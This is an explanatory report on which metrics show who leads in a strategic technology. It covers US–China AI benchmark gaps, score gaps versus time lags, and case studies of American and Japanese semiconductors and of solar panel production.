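# Which Metrics Reveal Who Is Ahead in Deploying a Strategic Technology

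## What being ahead means and how a metric can be tested

Governments, companies and researchers try to determine which country leads in a technology using measures such as scientific papers, patents, test scores, processors, installed machines and users. A lead metric is any such number used as evidence that one country or firm is ahead of another. Officials use lead metrics when deciding on subsidies, export controls and research budgets, but two carefully constructed metrics can support opposite conclusions.

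In spring 2026, two assessments of American and Chinese artificial intelligence appeared to conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, described the performance gap between the two countries' best models as "effectively closed". CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the strongest Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the American frontier. Both findings can be true, because Stanford compared scores at a single date, while CAISI compared the dates at which each side reached a given level.

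### Four meanings of "ahead"

A country can be ahead in a technology because its people invented it, because its versions perform best, because its economy uses it most, or because its firms earn the most from it or control supplies that everyone else needs. One country often leads in several of these ways, since the inventor has a head start in the others, but different countries can also lead in different ways.

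Invention and possession are the easiest to tell apart. In *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, Schmid warns that the research metrics he designed at RAND for the US Department of Defense measure only a country's ability to push the frontier forward. They miss whatever a state buys, copies or steals, and he cites the spread of atomic weapons and rockets after the Second World War to show how much a state can gain that way. Use differs from both. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that analysts should give more weight to diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday productive use across an economy. On profit, analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations expect that the countries with the best AI models will not necessarily gain the most from them economically, because labour markets, public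 finances and supply-chain alliances also matter.

The value of a performance lead depends on the prize. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. If a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest, even the smallest lead wins the whole contract. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a person who only wants to beat human players gains nothing by switching to the strongest engine.

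### Families of metrics

Most lead metrics belong to one of five families, and each family is relevant mainly to some meanings of "ahead".

| Family | Typical numbers | Meaning it bears on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research counts | Papers, citations, patents | First to invent | Whether anyone builds or uses the result |
| Test scores | Benchmark results, laboratory records | Best performance | Cost, and reliability outside the test |
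| Stocks of equipment | Factories, chips, data centres | Capacity for later performance or use | Whether the equipment is busy |
| Deployment counts | Base stations, robotaxis, subscribers | Largest use | How much each unit does |
| Cost and market share | Price per unit, share of world sales | Profit or control of supply | Whether sellers make money at that price |

Market share differs from the other four families of metrics because it is often the outcome they are supposed to forecast. An analyst can use market share at one date as a metric and market share at a later date as the result.

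Even within a single family of metrics, the leader can depend on which metric is used. Schmid found that in 2017 and 2018 the United States published the most highly cited AI papers while China took out the most AI patents, even after he adjusted for patent quality. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) distinguishes work in areas that are visibly gathering pace from work that later turns science in a direction few people expected. The United States and Europe are losing share in the first kind of work but keep their lead in the second. Ordinary publication and citation counts don't separate the two, and they mostly reflect past leadership.

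Some analysts combine several metrics into one ranking, called a composite index. Castro and McLaughlin (2021), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, scored China, the European Union and the United States on some thirty metrics worth 100 points in all. They divided the points for each metric in proportion to the three totals. For example, China had 214 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States 113 and the EU 91, so China received 51% of the points for that metric. Castro and McLaughlin set the point values by their own judgement of what matters. China gained on the United States in more than half of the metrics that they updated from their 2019 edition, yet the overall American lead grew slightly because American firms did very well on heavily weighted metrics such as venture capital. Schmid declined to build a composite because earlier researchers had found that changing the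 weighting method could reorder the countries.

A composite can also measure something other than what its readers have in mind. In November 2024, Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) combined 42 indicators and concluded that the United States was "quickly pulling away" from China. Less than a year and a half later, the same institute said the performance gap had closed. The earlier ranking included measures such as private investment and the number of notable models each country had released (61 American and 15 Chinese in 2023), whereas the later comparison was between the best American model and the best Chinese one.

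### Stocks, flows and the size of the country

A stock is the total in existence at a date, and a flow is the amount added or used per period. Federal Reserve (2025) figures for data centres include both. In 2024 the United States hosted about 4,049 data centres and the EU about 2,250, a ratio of 1.8 to one. That year the United States added 5.8 gigawatts of capacity and the EU 1.6, a ratio of 3.6 to one. The larger ratio for the flow suggests that the American lead is widening, but the comparison is rough because the stock is a count of buildings of every size, while the flow is measured in electrical power.

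The choice of metric can change which country appears to be ahead. Suppose country A has 50 million people and country B has 200 million, and both are installing a new kind of factory robot.

| | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed (stock) | 100,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Robots added this year (flow) | 10,000 | 30,000 | B |
| Robots per 1,000 people | 2.0 | 0.3 | A |
| Utilisation | 40% | 80% | B |
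| Robots at work at any moment | 40,000 | 48,000 | B |

If neither country scraps any robots and both keep adding them at this year's rate, B will match A's total in two years, but A will still have more than three times as many per person. Totals are better for judging a country's influence in world markets or its strength in a war, and per-person figures are better for judging how far a technology has spread into ordinary work. In Castro and McLaughlin's count of AI papers for 2018, China published the most, followed by the EU and then the United States, but the order reversed per million workers, with 98 for the United States, 81 for the EU and 32 for China.

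### Score gap and time lag

When the metric is a test score, analysts report the distance between two competitors as either a score gap or a time lag. The score gap is the difference between their results on the same test at the same date. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. Suppose that A and B also enter their best robots each year in a test marked out of 100, that A halves its errors every year, and that B matches each of A's scores exactly twelve months later.

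| Year | A's score | B's score | Score gap | Time lag | Longest job, A | Longest job, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 52 | 24 | 12 months | 2.5 steps | 1.1 steps |
| 2 | 88 | 76 | 12 | 12 months | 5.4 steps | 2.5 steps |
| 3 | 94 | 88 | 6 | 12 months | 11.2 steps | 5.4 steps |
| 4 | 97 | 94 | 3 | 12 months | 22.8 steps | 11.2 steps |

The score gap shrinks by seven-eighths, but the time lag stays the same. The last two columns treat the score as the chance of getting one step of a job right, and give the number of steps in the longest job that the robot finishes half the time. On that measure, A's lead grows from about one and a half steps to eleven and a half.

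Fogelson and colleagues work out when this happens for AI. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on compute (the processing power for training and running models) grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the effective compute of both grows, by a factor of *b* per year for the frontier developer and a smaller factor *a* for the other. Let *P*(*C*) be performance at effective compute *C*, and let both start from *C*₀. After *t* years the gap is

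*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀).

If *P* has a ceiling, as any score out of 100 does, both terms approach the same limit and the gap shrinks to zero no matter how fast the frontier developer spends. Fogelson and colleagues call such metrics "meek". If *P* has no ceiling, the gap closes only when *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is very slow. Otherwise the metric is "mighty" and some gap is permanent. The same underlying error rate drives both the length of job a model can finish, which is a mighty metric, and its accuracy on jobs of a fixed length, which is a meek one.

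A shrinking score gap on a bounded test is therefore weak evidence of catching up, because the maximum score eventually makes the gap shrink as long as the follower keeps sharing in the field's general progress. Even then, the gap on a meek metric can widen for years before it narrows.

Time lags have their own weakness because they depend on the leader's pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index, or four months. This implies that the leaders gained about two points a month. If they slowed to one point a month, the same 8-point gap would become an eight-month lag, even if the followers did no worse.

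### Testing a metric against what followed

A metric of who is ahead is useful for policy only if it has predictive validity, meaning that its value at one date predicts a separately measured outcome at a later date. Psychologists, who developed the idea for mental tests, distinguish this from concurrent validity, where the score and the outcome are measured at the same time. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the choice of check matters for AI benchmarks. Benchmarks of economic ability did not form a distinct group in an analysis of how scores vary together. But when Zhu predicted a hidden benchmark's scores from the other benchmarks, several underlying abilities gave better predictions than one general ability with linear methods, and worse predictions with tree-based methods. Even this second check only tests how well benchmarks predict each other, which is much easier than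 predicting outcomes in an industry.

For past contests between countries, the test has four steps:

1. Fix the metric at a date, using the figure that people had at the time.
2. Name the outcome that the metric was supposed to forecast, such as world market share or paid use, before looking at what happened.
3. Look five to ten years on.
4. Compare the result with the naive guess that the country already in front stays in front.

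Today's AI metrics are too new for step 3. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, prefers to test a method on the problem itself but accepts analogous cases when the wait would be too long. Semiconductors, solar panels, 5G and autonomous vehicles are analogous cases with published rankings and known results. Naming the outcome early matters because the verdict on a metric can depend on which outcome is chosen. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, graded old forecasts and found them at least 76% accurate, though the figure depended on what counted as accurate.

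The naive guess is harder to beat than it looks. Morlidge, cited in the forecasting textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, found that half of the forecasts made in several businesses did no better than assuming no change. Armstrong describes a US Army sergeant named Finley who forecast tornadoes in 1884 and was right 917 times out of 934, or 98.2%. If Finley had said "no tornado" every time, he would have been right 920 times, or 98.5%, but he would have missed all 14 tornadoes, 11 of which he correctly forecast.

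Technological leads may well be similar to the weather. If the leading country usually stays ahead, a metric can be less accurate overall than simply guessing that it will, and still be valuable if it warns of the few occasions when the lead changes. False alarms also matter. Only 11 of Finley's 25 tornado forecasts were correct, and a government that launched an industrial programme after every warning from a metric with that record would waste more than half of its programmes.

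The test has serious limits. Four technologies are so few that coin flips would call at least three of the four contests correctly almost a third of the time. The sample is also not random, because people remember contests in which the lead changed, and a sample of famous cases makes the naive guess look worse than it is. Hindsight can also bias the choice of outcome, since almost any metric succeeds if the analyst may choose afterwards what it was predicting. The best protection is to judge each metric by the claim its users made for it at the time. Finally, governments may act on what a metric shows. If a ministry sees its country's share falling, subsidises its firms and wins the share back, the metric appears to have given a false alarm even though the warning was sound, and no one can observe what would have happened without the subsidy.

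A metric can also become less reliable when people react to it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control, a principle now known as Goodhart's law. A metric works because it normally rises together with something harder to observe. Once people earn money or prestige for raising the metric, they look for the easiest way to do so, which often doesn't improve what it was meant to track. Schmid notes that cash rewards for publishing appear to have produced a glut of low-quality papers in China, which is why he counts only the most cited tenth. Test scores are open to the same pressure. In 2025, as Stanford HAI recounts, critics accused Meta of tuning special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a public leaderboard, which the company disputed.

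## Semiconductors: Japan's memory-chip lead and the American recovery

Semiconductor chips make a good first test because the lead changed hands twice. American engineers built the first transistor in 1947 and the first integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon, in 1958 and 1959. American firms led world sales until Japanese firms passed them in 1986, and regained the lead by the mid-1990s. Officials and trade bodies published figures throughout, so their conclusions from around 1988 can be compared with the state of the industry in 1996 or 1998.

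### Memory chips and market share

Japanese firms challenged American chipmakers in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chip that holds a computer's working data. DRAMs are standard goods, so buyers can switch freely between makers, and a new generation with four times the capacity arrived every three or four years. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) gives the highest market share that each country's firms reached in each generation. The dates come from *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996).

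| DRAM generation | Introduced | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1970 | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | 1973 | 83% | 17% |
| 16K | 1976 | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | 1979 | 29% | 71% |
| 256K | 1982 | 8% | 92% |
| 1M | 1985 | 4% | 96% |
| 4M | 1989 | 2% | 98% |

Japanese firms got their opening in the 16K generation, when a recession delayed American investment and the leading American makers ran into production problems. For the 64K chip they scaled up a process they already knew, while American firms insisted on new designs and lost time. When prices collapsed in 1985, all the American firms that sold chips on the open market gave up DRAMs except Texas Instruments, which made its DRAMs in Japan, and Micron, in Idaho.

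These shares leave out the chips that IBM and AT&T made for their own machines. The omission is large, since Irwin describes IBM as by far the world's largest chip producer in the mid-1980s.

The American share of all chip sales fell later and by less. The figures below come from several counts that don't match exactly.

| Date | All chips: US | All chips: Japan | DRAM: US | DRAM: Japan | DRAM: South Korea |
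|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–79 | over 60% | under 30% | 70% | under 30% | |
| 1980 | over 50% | about 25% | | | |
| Mid-1985 | 45% | 45% | | | |
| 1986 | second | first | 20% | 75% | |
| 1987 | | | | 80% | |
| 1988 | lowest point | first | | | |
| 1993 | first | second | | | |
| 1995 | over 43% | 37% | 14% | 42% | 32% |
| 1996 | | | 13% | 44% | 36% |
| 1998 | | | | | 41% |

Most of the figures up to 1986 come from Irwin. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* gives those for 1980 and 1987 and the two changes of leader. Mehuron's *Who's Up in the Chip Wars?* (1996) gives the low point of 1988 and the overall shares for 1995. The DRAM shares for 1995 and 1996 are sums over the ten largest makers listed by Langlois and Steinmueller, so they slightly understate each country's share. For 1998, SK hynix published estimates by the research firm IDC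 that gave Samsung 20.1% of DRAM sales and the merging Hyundai and LG businesses 20.8%.

Sources differ on when American suppliers regained the lead. The museum dates it to 1993, while *DRAM market down* (2002) reports that the market researcher Dataquest dated it to 1996.

Exchange rates also distorted market shares, because analysts compared sales in dollars. Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989) lists rates of 238 yen to the dollar for 1985, 167 for 1986 and 130 for 1988. A Japanese firm with unchanged yen revenue therefore appeared to grow by 43% in 1986. If Japan and the United States had each started with 45% of the market, as in mid-1985, and all Japanese sales had been in yen, the currency change alone would have raised Japan's share to 54% and cut the American share to 38%. The real effect was smaller because Japanese firms also exported at dollar prices, but some of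 Japan's gain on the United States in 1986, when it took the lead, came from the exchange rate.

### Capital spending and yields

Capital spending was an equally gloomy indicator. According to census figures that Irwin reproduces, new investment by the US industry grew from $283 million in 1975 to $2.8 billion in 1985, then dropped by a third to $1.9 billion in 1987. Langlois and Steinmueller explain that investment was unsteady because most American chip makers were fairly small firms without cash reserves. They therefore cut back in every slump and built too late in every boom. Their Japanese rivals were divisions of large electronics groups, which could move money in from other businesses.

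By 1987 the value of American shipments had passed its 1984 peak, and by 1991 it was 88% above its 1986 low. An analyst who relied on capital spending in 1987 would have forecast further decline, because the industry was growing with less investment for each dollar of sales. Investment was about 10% to 13% of shipments between 1987 and 1991, compared with 17% in 1985. This fits a shift towards products in which design mattered more than factory scale.

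Yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work, was the main measure of manufacturing skill. Langlois and Steinmueller cite a 1992 report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, in which American yields rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991, while Japanese yields rose from 75% to 93%. Japan's advantage in good chips per wafer therefore fell from 25% to 11%, a real gain for the Americans because a chip maker earns its money on good chips. The shrinking gap in yields might mean little by itself, since yield has a ceiling of 100%, and the American reject rate fell more slowly than the Japanese rate, going from 1.6 times as high to 2.3 times.

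### The forecasts and the remedies

Most official bodies took these numbers as the start of a long decline. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 1987 that people might one day see the problem as a turning point in the nation's history. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*, a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology blamed the industry's too "fragmented" structure in 1989. In *Semiconductors and SEMATECH*, Dempsey, an army officer, called Japan the "irrefutable" world leader as of 1989.

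Congress created a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors in 1988. Its first report to the president, in November 1989, was titled *A strategic industry at risk*. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip Industry Losing Ground, Report Says* (1991) summarised the second, which found that the industry was still losing ground and warned of "serious and long-lasting" damage to the economy unless the trend reversed. The committee urged a broad effort to get American firms into the new markets of broadband communications, advanced displays, and intelligent vehicles and highways. Yet the American share of world sales had reached its lowest point in 1988, so the decline the second report described had ended more than two years earlier.

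The forecasters gave DRAM so much weight because they saw it as a technology driver, a simple product that helps chip makers improve their processes because they make it in enormous volume. Most American companies feared that without DRAMs they would fall behind in everything else. On this view, losing the DRAM market was a sign that the whole industry would be lost. According to a Cato Institute analysis from the time, American firms that sold on the open market went from 100% of the US DRAM market in 1975 to 5% in 1986, but their share of all chips fell only from 60% to just under 50% by 1985.

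Five American chip makers founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977, and in 1985 it petitioned the US government over trade barriers in Japan. In the resulting US-Japan agreement of September 1986, Japan promised to stop its firms "dumping" chips (selling them abroad below a fair price) in the United States and other markets, and to help foreign producers reach 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In March 1987 President Reagan judged that Japan had broken the agreement and announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, the largest American retaliation against Japan since the Second World War. DRAM prices soared in 1988, and American computer makers, who had to pay them, organised against the agreement. The two governments dropped the dumping rules when they renegotiated in 1991 but kept the 20% target, and foreign firms reached 20.2% in the last quarter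 of 1992.

The second remedy was SEMATECH, a research consortium that fourteen American chip makers and the Defense Department set up in 1987. The government and the firms each paid about $100 million a year. The consortium worked on manufacturing rather than on new products. A review by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) lists lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), etching, deposition and manufacturing systems among SEMATECH's priorities. Engineers from member firms worked at its site in Austin, Texas, and then took what they had learned back to their companies.

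### How the lead changed hands again

American firms that left DRAM specialized in chips that were hard to design and sold at higher margins. Intel, the most important of them, had started the DRAM market in the early 1970s. After leaving it, Intel focused on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. In the late 1980s it stopped licensing its designs to other firms and began releasing new processors faster.

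Demand then moved towards what these firms sold. Computers accounted for 40% of the chips sold on the open market in 1989 and 50% in 1996, while the share going to consumer and automotive products fell from 28% to 23%. Sales of microprocessors grew much faster than sales of memory between 1988 and 1994. By 1996 North American companies made 72% of the world's microprocessors and related chips and Japanese companies 21%. Intel alone made 43%. Its 1998 revenue of $22.7 billion was more than that of the next three chip firms combined.

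Meanwhile, Japan lost its lead in memory chips to South Korea. Korean firms copied Japan's successful strategy of heavy investment in standard chips and close attention to manufacturing, and by the mid-1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker. The 1986 agreement may have helped them. Baldwin (1994) argues in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that its price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers. Most of those profits went to Japanese firms, but high prices also made the market more attractive to newcomers.

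DRAM prices collapsed in 1996, cutting DRAM revenue by nearly 40% and shrinking the whole chip market by 7% to $141 billion. Without DRAM, the market would have grown by 6%. Japan had specialized in memory chips and now had to share the shrinking DRAM market with Korea.

The fourth change was the split between designing chips and making them. Better design software and more standard production methods allowed a company to design a chip and hire another firm, called a foundry, to manufacture it. These "fabless" companies (a fab is a chip factory) could use the new foundries of East Asia. The mid-1980s were the industry's worst years by market share but by far the best in its history for new chip companies, most of which specialised in custom designs. The fragmentation that the MIT commission had criticised made it easier for American firms to try many designs at once.

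### A number from 1988 that pointed the right way

DRAM share had once been a good predictor. In mid-1979 Japanese firms held 42% of the market for 16K DRAMs, while American firms still had over 60% of all chip sales. The naive guess, that the current leader would stay ahead, favoured the United States. DRAM share pointed to a change, and Japan took the lead seven years later. In 1988 the naive guess and DRAM share both favoured Japan, and both were wrong within a decade.

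One reason is that DRAM was a small part of the market. Irwin reports that DRAMs made up 7% of American chip purchases in 1985. If DRAMs had about the same weight worldwide, the fall in the American DRAM share from 70% to 20% accounts for only about three and a half of the fifteen or more percentage points that American firms lost in the overall chip market. Much of the rest came from the growth of Japan's consumer electronics industry, which bought its chips mainly from Japanese makers.

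The better number was the share of each product taken separately. A country's total share *S* is a weighted sum,

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …,

where *s* is its share of a product and *w* is that product's weight in world sales. Suppose that country A has 70% of processors and 10% of memory, while B has 20% of processors and 70% of memory. If processors make up 30% of the market, B leads by 55% to 28%. If their weight doubles to 60%, A leads by 46% to 40%, although neither country has gained or lost any share of either product.

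An analyst could have made this calculation in 1989, because Dataquest's July estimates that year had separate tables for memory and for "microdevices", its category for microprocessors and related chips. End uses also pointed towards an American recovery. In 1984, data processing took 44% of American chip demand and consumer electronics only 8%, while consumer electronics took 47% of Japanese demand. But the analyst would also have needed to forecast that personal computers would outgrow video recorders and game consoles, and nobody could be sure of that. The count of new firms pointed towards recovery too, but in hindsight it is always possible to find some number that fits. Shares by product are better evidence because the total share is by definition built from them.

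### Whether policy caused the recovery

The Japanese museum credits the American recovery to the SIA, SEMATECH and related bodies, and the timing supports this. SEMATECH started in 1987, and the American share of sales began to recover after 1988. Yields improved, and after 1990 the United States also regained its lead in sales of chip-making equipment, the area closest to SEMATECH's work.

The market-access clause may have mattered too. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) put the usual Japanese share of Japan's chip market at about 90%, so a foreign share of 20% meant a gain of about ten points. If Japan bought a third of the world's chips, and American firms won all ten points from Japanese ones, the American share of world sales rose by about three points and the Japanese share fell by the same amount. That would shift the gap between them by six or seven points, which is as large as the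 whole American lead in 1995. But this estimate is close to an upper limit, because Korean and European firms also sold in Japan, and Japanese computer makers would have bought many of Intel's processors without any agreement.

The American recovery came in processors and custom designs rather than memory, which suggests that policy was not its main cause. The dumping rules protected memory, and SEMATECH worked on the manufacturing skills that memory makers need most, but the American share of DRAM sales fell from 20% in 1986 to about 13% in 1996. Baldwin concludes that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry because it didn't apply in Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign rivals did.

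Langlois and Steinmueller credit the American recovery mostly to design skills that American firms already had and to a lucky change in demand. They also say that American factories improved enough to benefit from that change, though they did not match Japan's. SEMATECH probably contributed to the improvement, but no one can say how much, because yields were also rising as firms copied Japanese quality control on their own. This evidence makes it hard to argue that the 1989 forecasts were sound and that policy prevented what they predicted.

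### The share of world chip-making capacity

The chip statistic that American officials have used most in recent years measures factory capacity instead of sales. *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), a report by Boston Consulting Group and the SIA, found that the United States had 37% of the world's chip-making capacity in 1990 and 12% in 2020. The report measures capacity in equivalent 8-inch wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. Its US figures cover factories on American soil, whoever owns them, but leave out plants that use smaller wafers or process fewer than 5,000 wafers a month.

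That definition makes 1990 a strange starting point. The 8-inch wafer was then new, and most of the world's factories still used smaller ones, so 37% was the American share of a young and fairly small part of the industry. The report's growth rates fit this reading, with counted capacity rising by about 20% a year worldwide in the 1990s, faster than in any later decade. American capacity grew by 7% a year over the full thirty years, or about eightfold, but the American share fell because world capacity grew by 11% a year.

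The same growth rates imply that the American share of capacity was about a fifth by 2000. Most of the fall from 37% to 12% therefore came in the 1990s, when American firms regained the lead in world sales. Both could happen because American fabless companies' sales count as American, while their chips are made in Taiwan or Korea. The capacity share would have been a very poor predictor of commercial success. It measures how much of the supply a country could keep making if trade stopped, but only crudely, because it adds up very different chips. In 2020 the American share was 30% for discrete, analog and optical chips, 12% for logic chips (which include processors) and 4% for memory.

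The United States had a smaller share of leading-edge capacity than of total capacity in 2022, but its leading-edge share is projected to grow more by 2032. SIA's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* puts the American share of capacity for the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres, at zero in 2022 and projects 28% for 2032. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projects an American share of only 14% of total capacity in 2032.

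### From the statistic to the CHIPS Act

After describing the falling share, the 2020 report compared costs. A factory in the United States cost about 30% more to build and run over ten years than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and government incentives accounted for 40% to 70% of the difference. The report estimated that a $50 billion federal programme would bring 19 new factories in ten years and raise the American share of the new capacity still open to competition from 6% to 24%. The SIA's members stood to receive much of this money. I-Connect007's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* records the association making the same case a year later, during the worldwide chip shortage.

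Congress authorised the subsidies at the start of 2021, according to *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022), which also begins from the decline in capacity share since 1990. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 then provided about $52 billion, including $39 billion for building and equipping factories. Value added gave less cause for alarm than capacity share. NIST's *Applied Economics in US Manufacturing* repeats the fall in capacity share from 37% to 12%, but also reports that the value added by American chip manufacturing was 26% higher in 2021 than in 2008. Brookings (2022) worried that governments would end up in a zero-sum contest over where factories were built.

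Even if every project goes ahead, the American share of world capacity will rise by only about four points from 2022 to 2032. SIA's *New Report Projects Positive Impact of CHIPS Act, but Challenges Remain* gives the share as 10% in 2022 and says that it would have fallen to 8% by 2032 without action. American capacity should triple over that decade, after growing 11% in the previous one, but the rest of the world would roughly double its capacity.

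By 2026 the evidence of recovery consisted mostly of plans and spending. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) counts more than $770 billion of announced investment since 2020. The Korean newspaper report *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다* (이, 2026) gives a forecast by the equipment makers' association SEMI that American spending on tools for the largest wafers will rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029. Such spending comes years before any chips, and companies can cancel announced investments. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a shift in policy from subsidising foundries to supporting everything that goes into AI computing.

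Politicians still mix up sales and capacity. In July 2026 President Trump said that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC would double its Arizona site and that the American share of the chip market would reach 50%. Taiwan's economy minister replied, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026), that TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including advanced packaging, and that the United States would never match that number. American companies had already passed 50% by sales. LaRocca reports that they had 53.4% of the world market in 2025, their highest share since 1984, after a surge in demand from AI data centres. But the United States was still far below 50% by capacity.

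Suppliers of the machines and materials used in chip factories also make some of them outside their home regions. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reports an SIA finding that the American industry buys 95% of these inputs from companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan. Those regions make only 68% of them.

### China's self-sufficiency target

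China's case is easier to judge because it set a target in advance. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed for the country to meet 70% of its own chip needs by 2025. *China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency* (Manners, 2026) puts the figure for 2024 at around 33%.

Capacity share would have given a much more favourable forecast, because it includes foreign-owned factories and counts a wafer of simple chips the same as a wafer of advanced processors. In 2020 Varas and colleagues expected China to have 24% of the world's chip-making capacity by 2030, the largest share of any country. That was about equal to Chinese device makers' share of world chip demand, so by this measure China would be close to self-sufficient. Foreign companies owned three-quarters of the capacity in China in 2020.

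The equipment figures also suggest more progress towards Chinese self-sufficiency than the figures for advanced chips do. Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and above the official target of 30%, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). For chips of 7 nanometres and below, where American export controls limit what China can buy, Financial News (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that domestic factories fell 92% short of demand in 2025. A group of 13 Chinese chip executives has drawn up a plan for 80% self-sufficiency in all chips by 2030. Goldman Sachs expects domestic supply of advanced wafers to grow by 46% a year, but still forecasts a 34% shortfall in 2035.

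## Solar panels: installations, laboratory records and factories

Solar panels are a test of deployment counts, a metric that hardly mattered in the chip contest. Germany had more panels installed than any other country in 2005 and 2010, but European factories now make about 0.2% of the world's supply. China had almost none installed in 2005 and now makes most of the world's panels.

Making a panel takes four stages. Refiners turn silicon into very pure silicon, called polysilicon. Factories then melt it into blocks and slice them into thin wafers, process the wafers into cells that turn light into electricity, and join the cells into panels, also called modules. Companies measure their output in watts, the power a panel produces in standard test sunlight. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). The outcome to predict is each country's share of world output at each stage, ten or more years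 after the test date.

### The rankings in 2005 and 2010

IEA PVPS, the solar power programme of the International Energy Agency (IEA), surveys the industry every year. The table below uses its *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (2011) and its survey for 2005. The programme's budget tables leave out China.

| Metric | Germany | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels installed, end of 2005 (MW) | 1,980 | 1,422 | 479 | about 70 |
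| Panels installed, end of 2010 (MW) | 17,370 | 3,618 | 2,534 | 800 |
| Watts installed per person, 2010 | 212 | 28 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Cells made in 2005 (MW) | 342 | 824 | 156 | about 150 |
| Cells made in 2010 (MW) | 2,700 | 2,311 | 1,133 | 9,000 |
| Public research budget, 2005 ($ million) | 52 | 37 | 76 | |
| Public research budget, 2010 ($ million) | over 84 | 68 | 172 | |

In 2005 Germany led in installations, Japan in cell production and the United States in research spending. China was last in installations and cell production, though it made almost as many cells as the United States. In 2010 China made more cells than the other three countries combined, while Germany still led in installations and the United States in research spending.

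These counts are rough. Germany added 603 MW of panels in 2005 according to IEMA's *Germany remains world leader in PV market* (2006), 837 MW according to Shepard (2006), in *1,460MW of Photovoltaic Power Installed in 2005*, and 906 MW in the later IEA PVPS tables. Germany is ahead of Japan on all three figures, because Japan added only about 290 MW. Production figures also vary. Jäger-Waldau (2011), in *Quo Vadis photovoltaics 2011*, found estimates of world cell output in 2010 from 18 to 27 GW, partly because some companies reported shipments and others reported sales or production.

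The best-known metric of laboratory skill is the *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart*, which the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory) keeps. Efficiency is the share of the light's energy that a cell turns into electricity, and a record counts only if an independent test laboratory confirms it. The chart goes back to 1976. Of the 84 names in its key to record holders, 38 are American, 11 Japanese, nine German and six Chinese.

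Laboratory efficiency records are a poor guide to where factories will be. The University of New South Wales in Australia held the record for ordinary silicon cells, about 25%, from 2005 to 2010, but Australian factories made only 8 MW of cells in 2010, out of about 24,000 MW worldwide. China's major records came after it already dominated the industry. In 2023 the Chinese company Longi set a record of 33.9% for a cell that adds a second light-absorbing material to silicon, and also reached 27.09% with a silicon cell, according to pv magazine's *NREL updates interactive chart of solar cell efficiency* (2024).

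### Shares of world production, stage by stage

The 2024 shares come from IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025). For 2010, the wafer figure is a share of capacity, and the polysilicon and module figures are shares of total output in the countries the programme surveyed.

| Stage | China 2010 | Germany 2010 | Japan 2010 | US 2010 | China 2024 | US 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
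| Polysilicon | 30% | 20% | 4% | 28% | 93.2% | 1.6% |
| Wafers | over 55% | | | | 96.5% | under 0.3% |
| Cells | 38% | 12% | 10% | 5% | 90.1% | 0.6% |
| Modules | 49% | 12% | 11% | 6% | 86.5% | 3.2% |

Germany still made 3.1% of the world's polysilicon in 2024, but all of Europe made only 0.2% of the cells and 0.2% of the modules. Japan made less than 1% at every stage.

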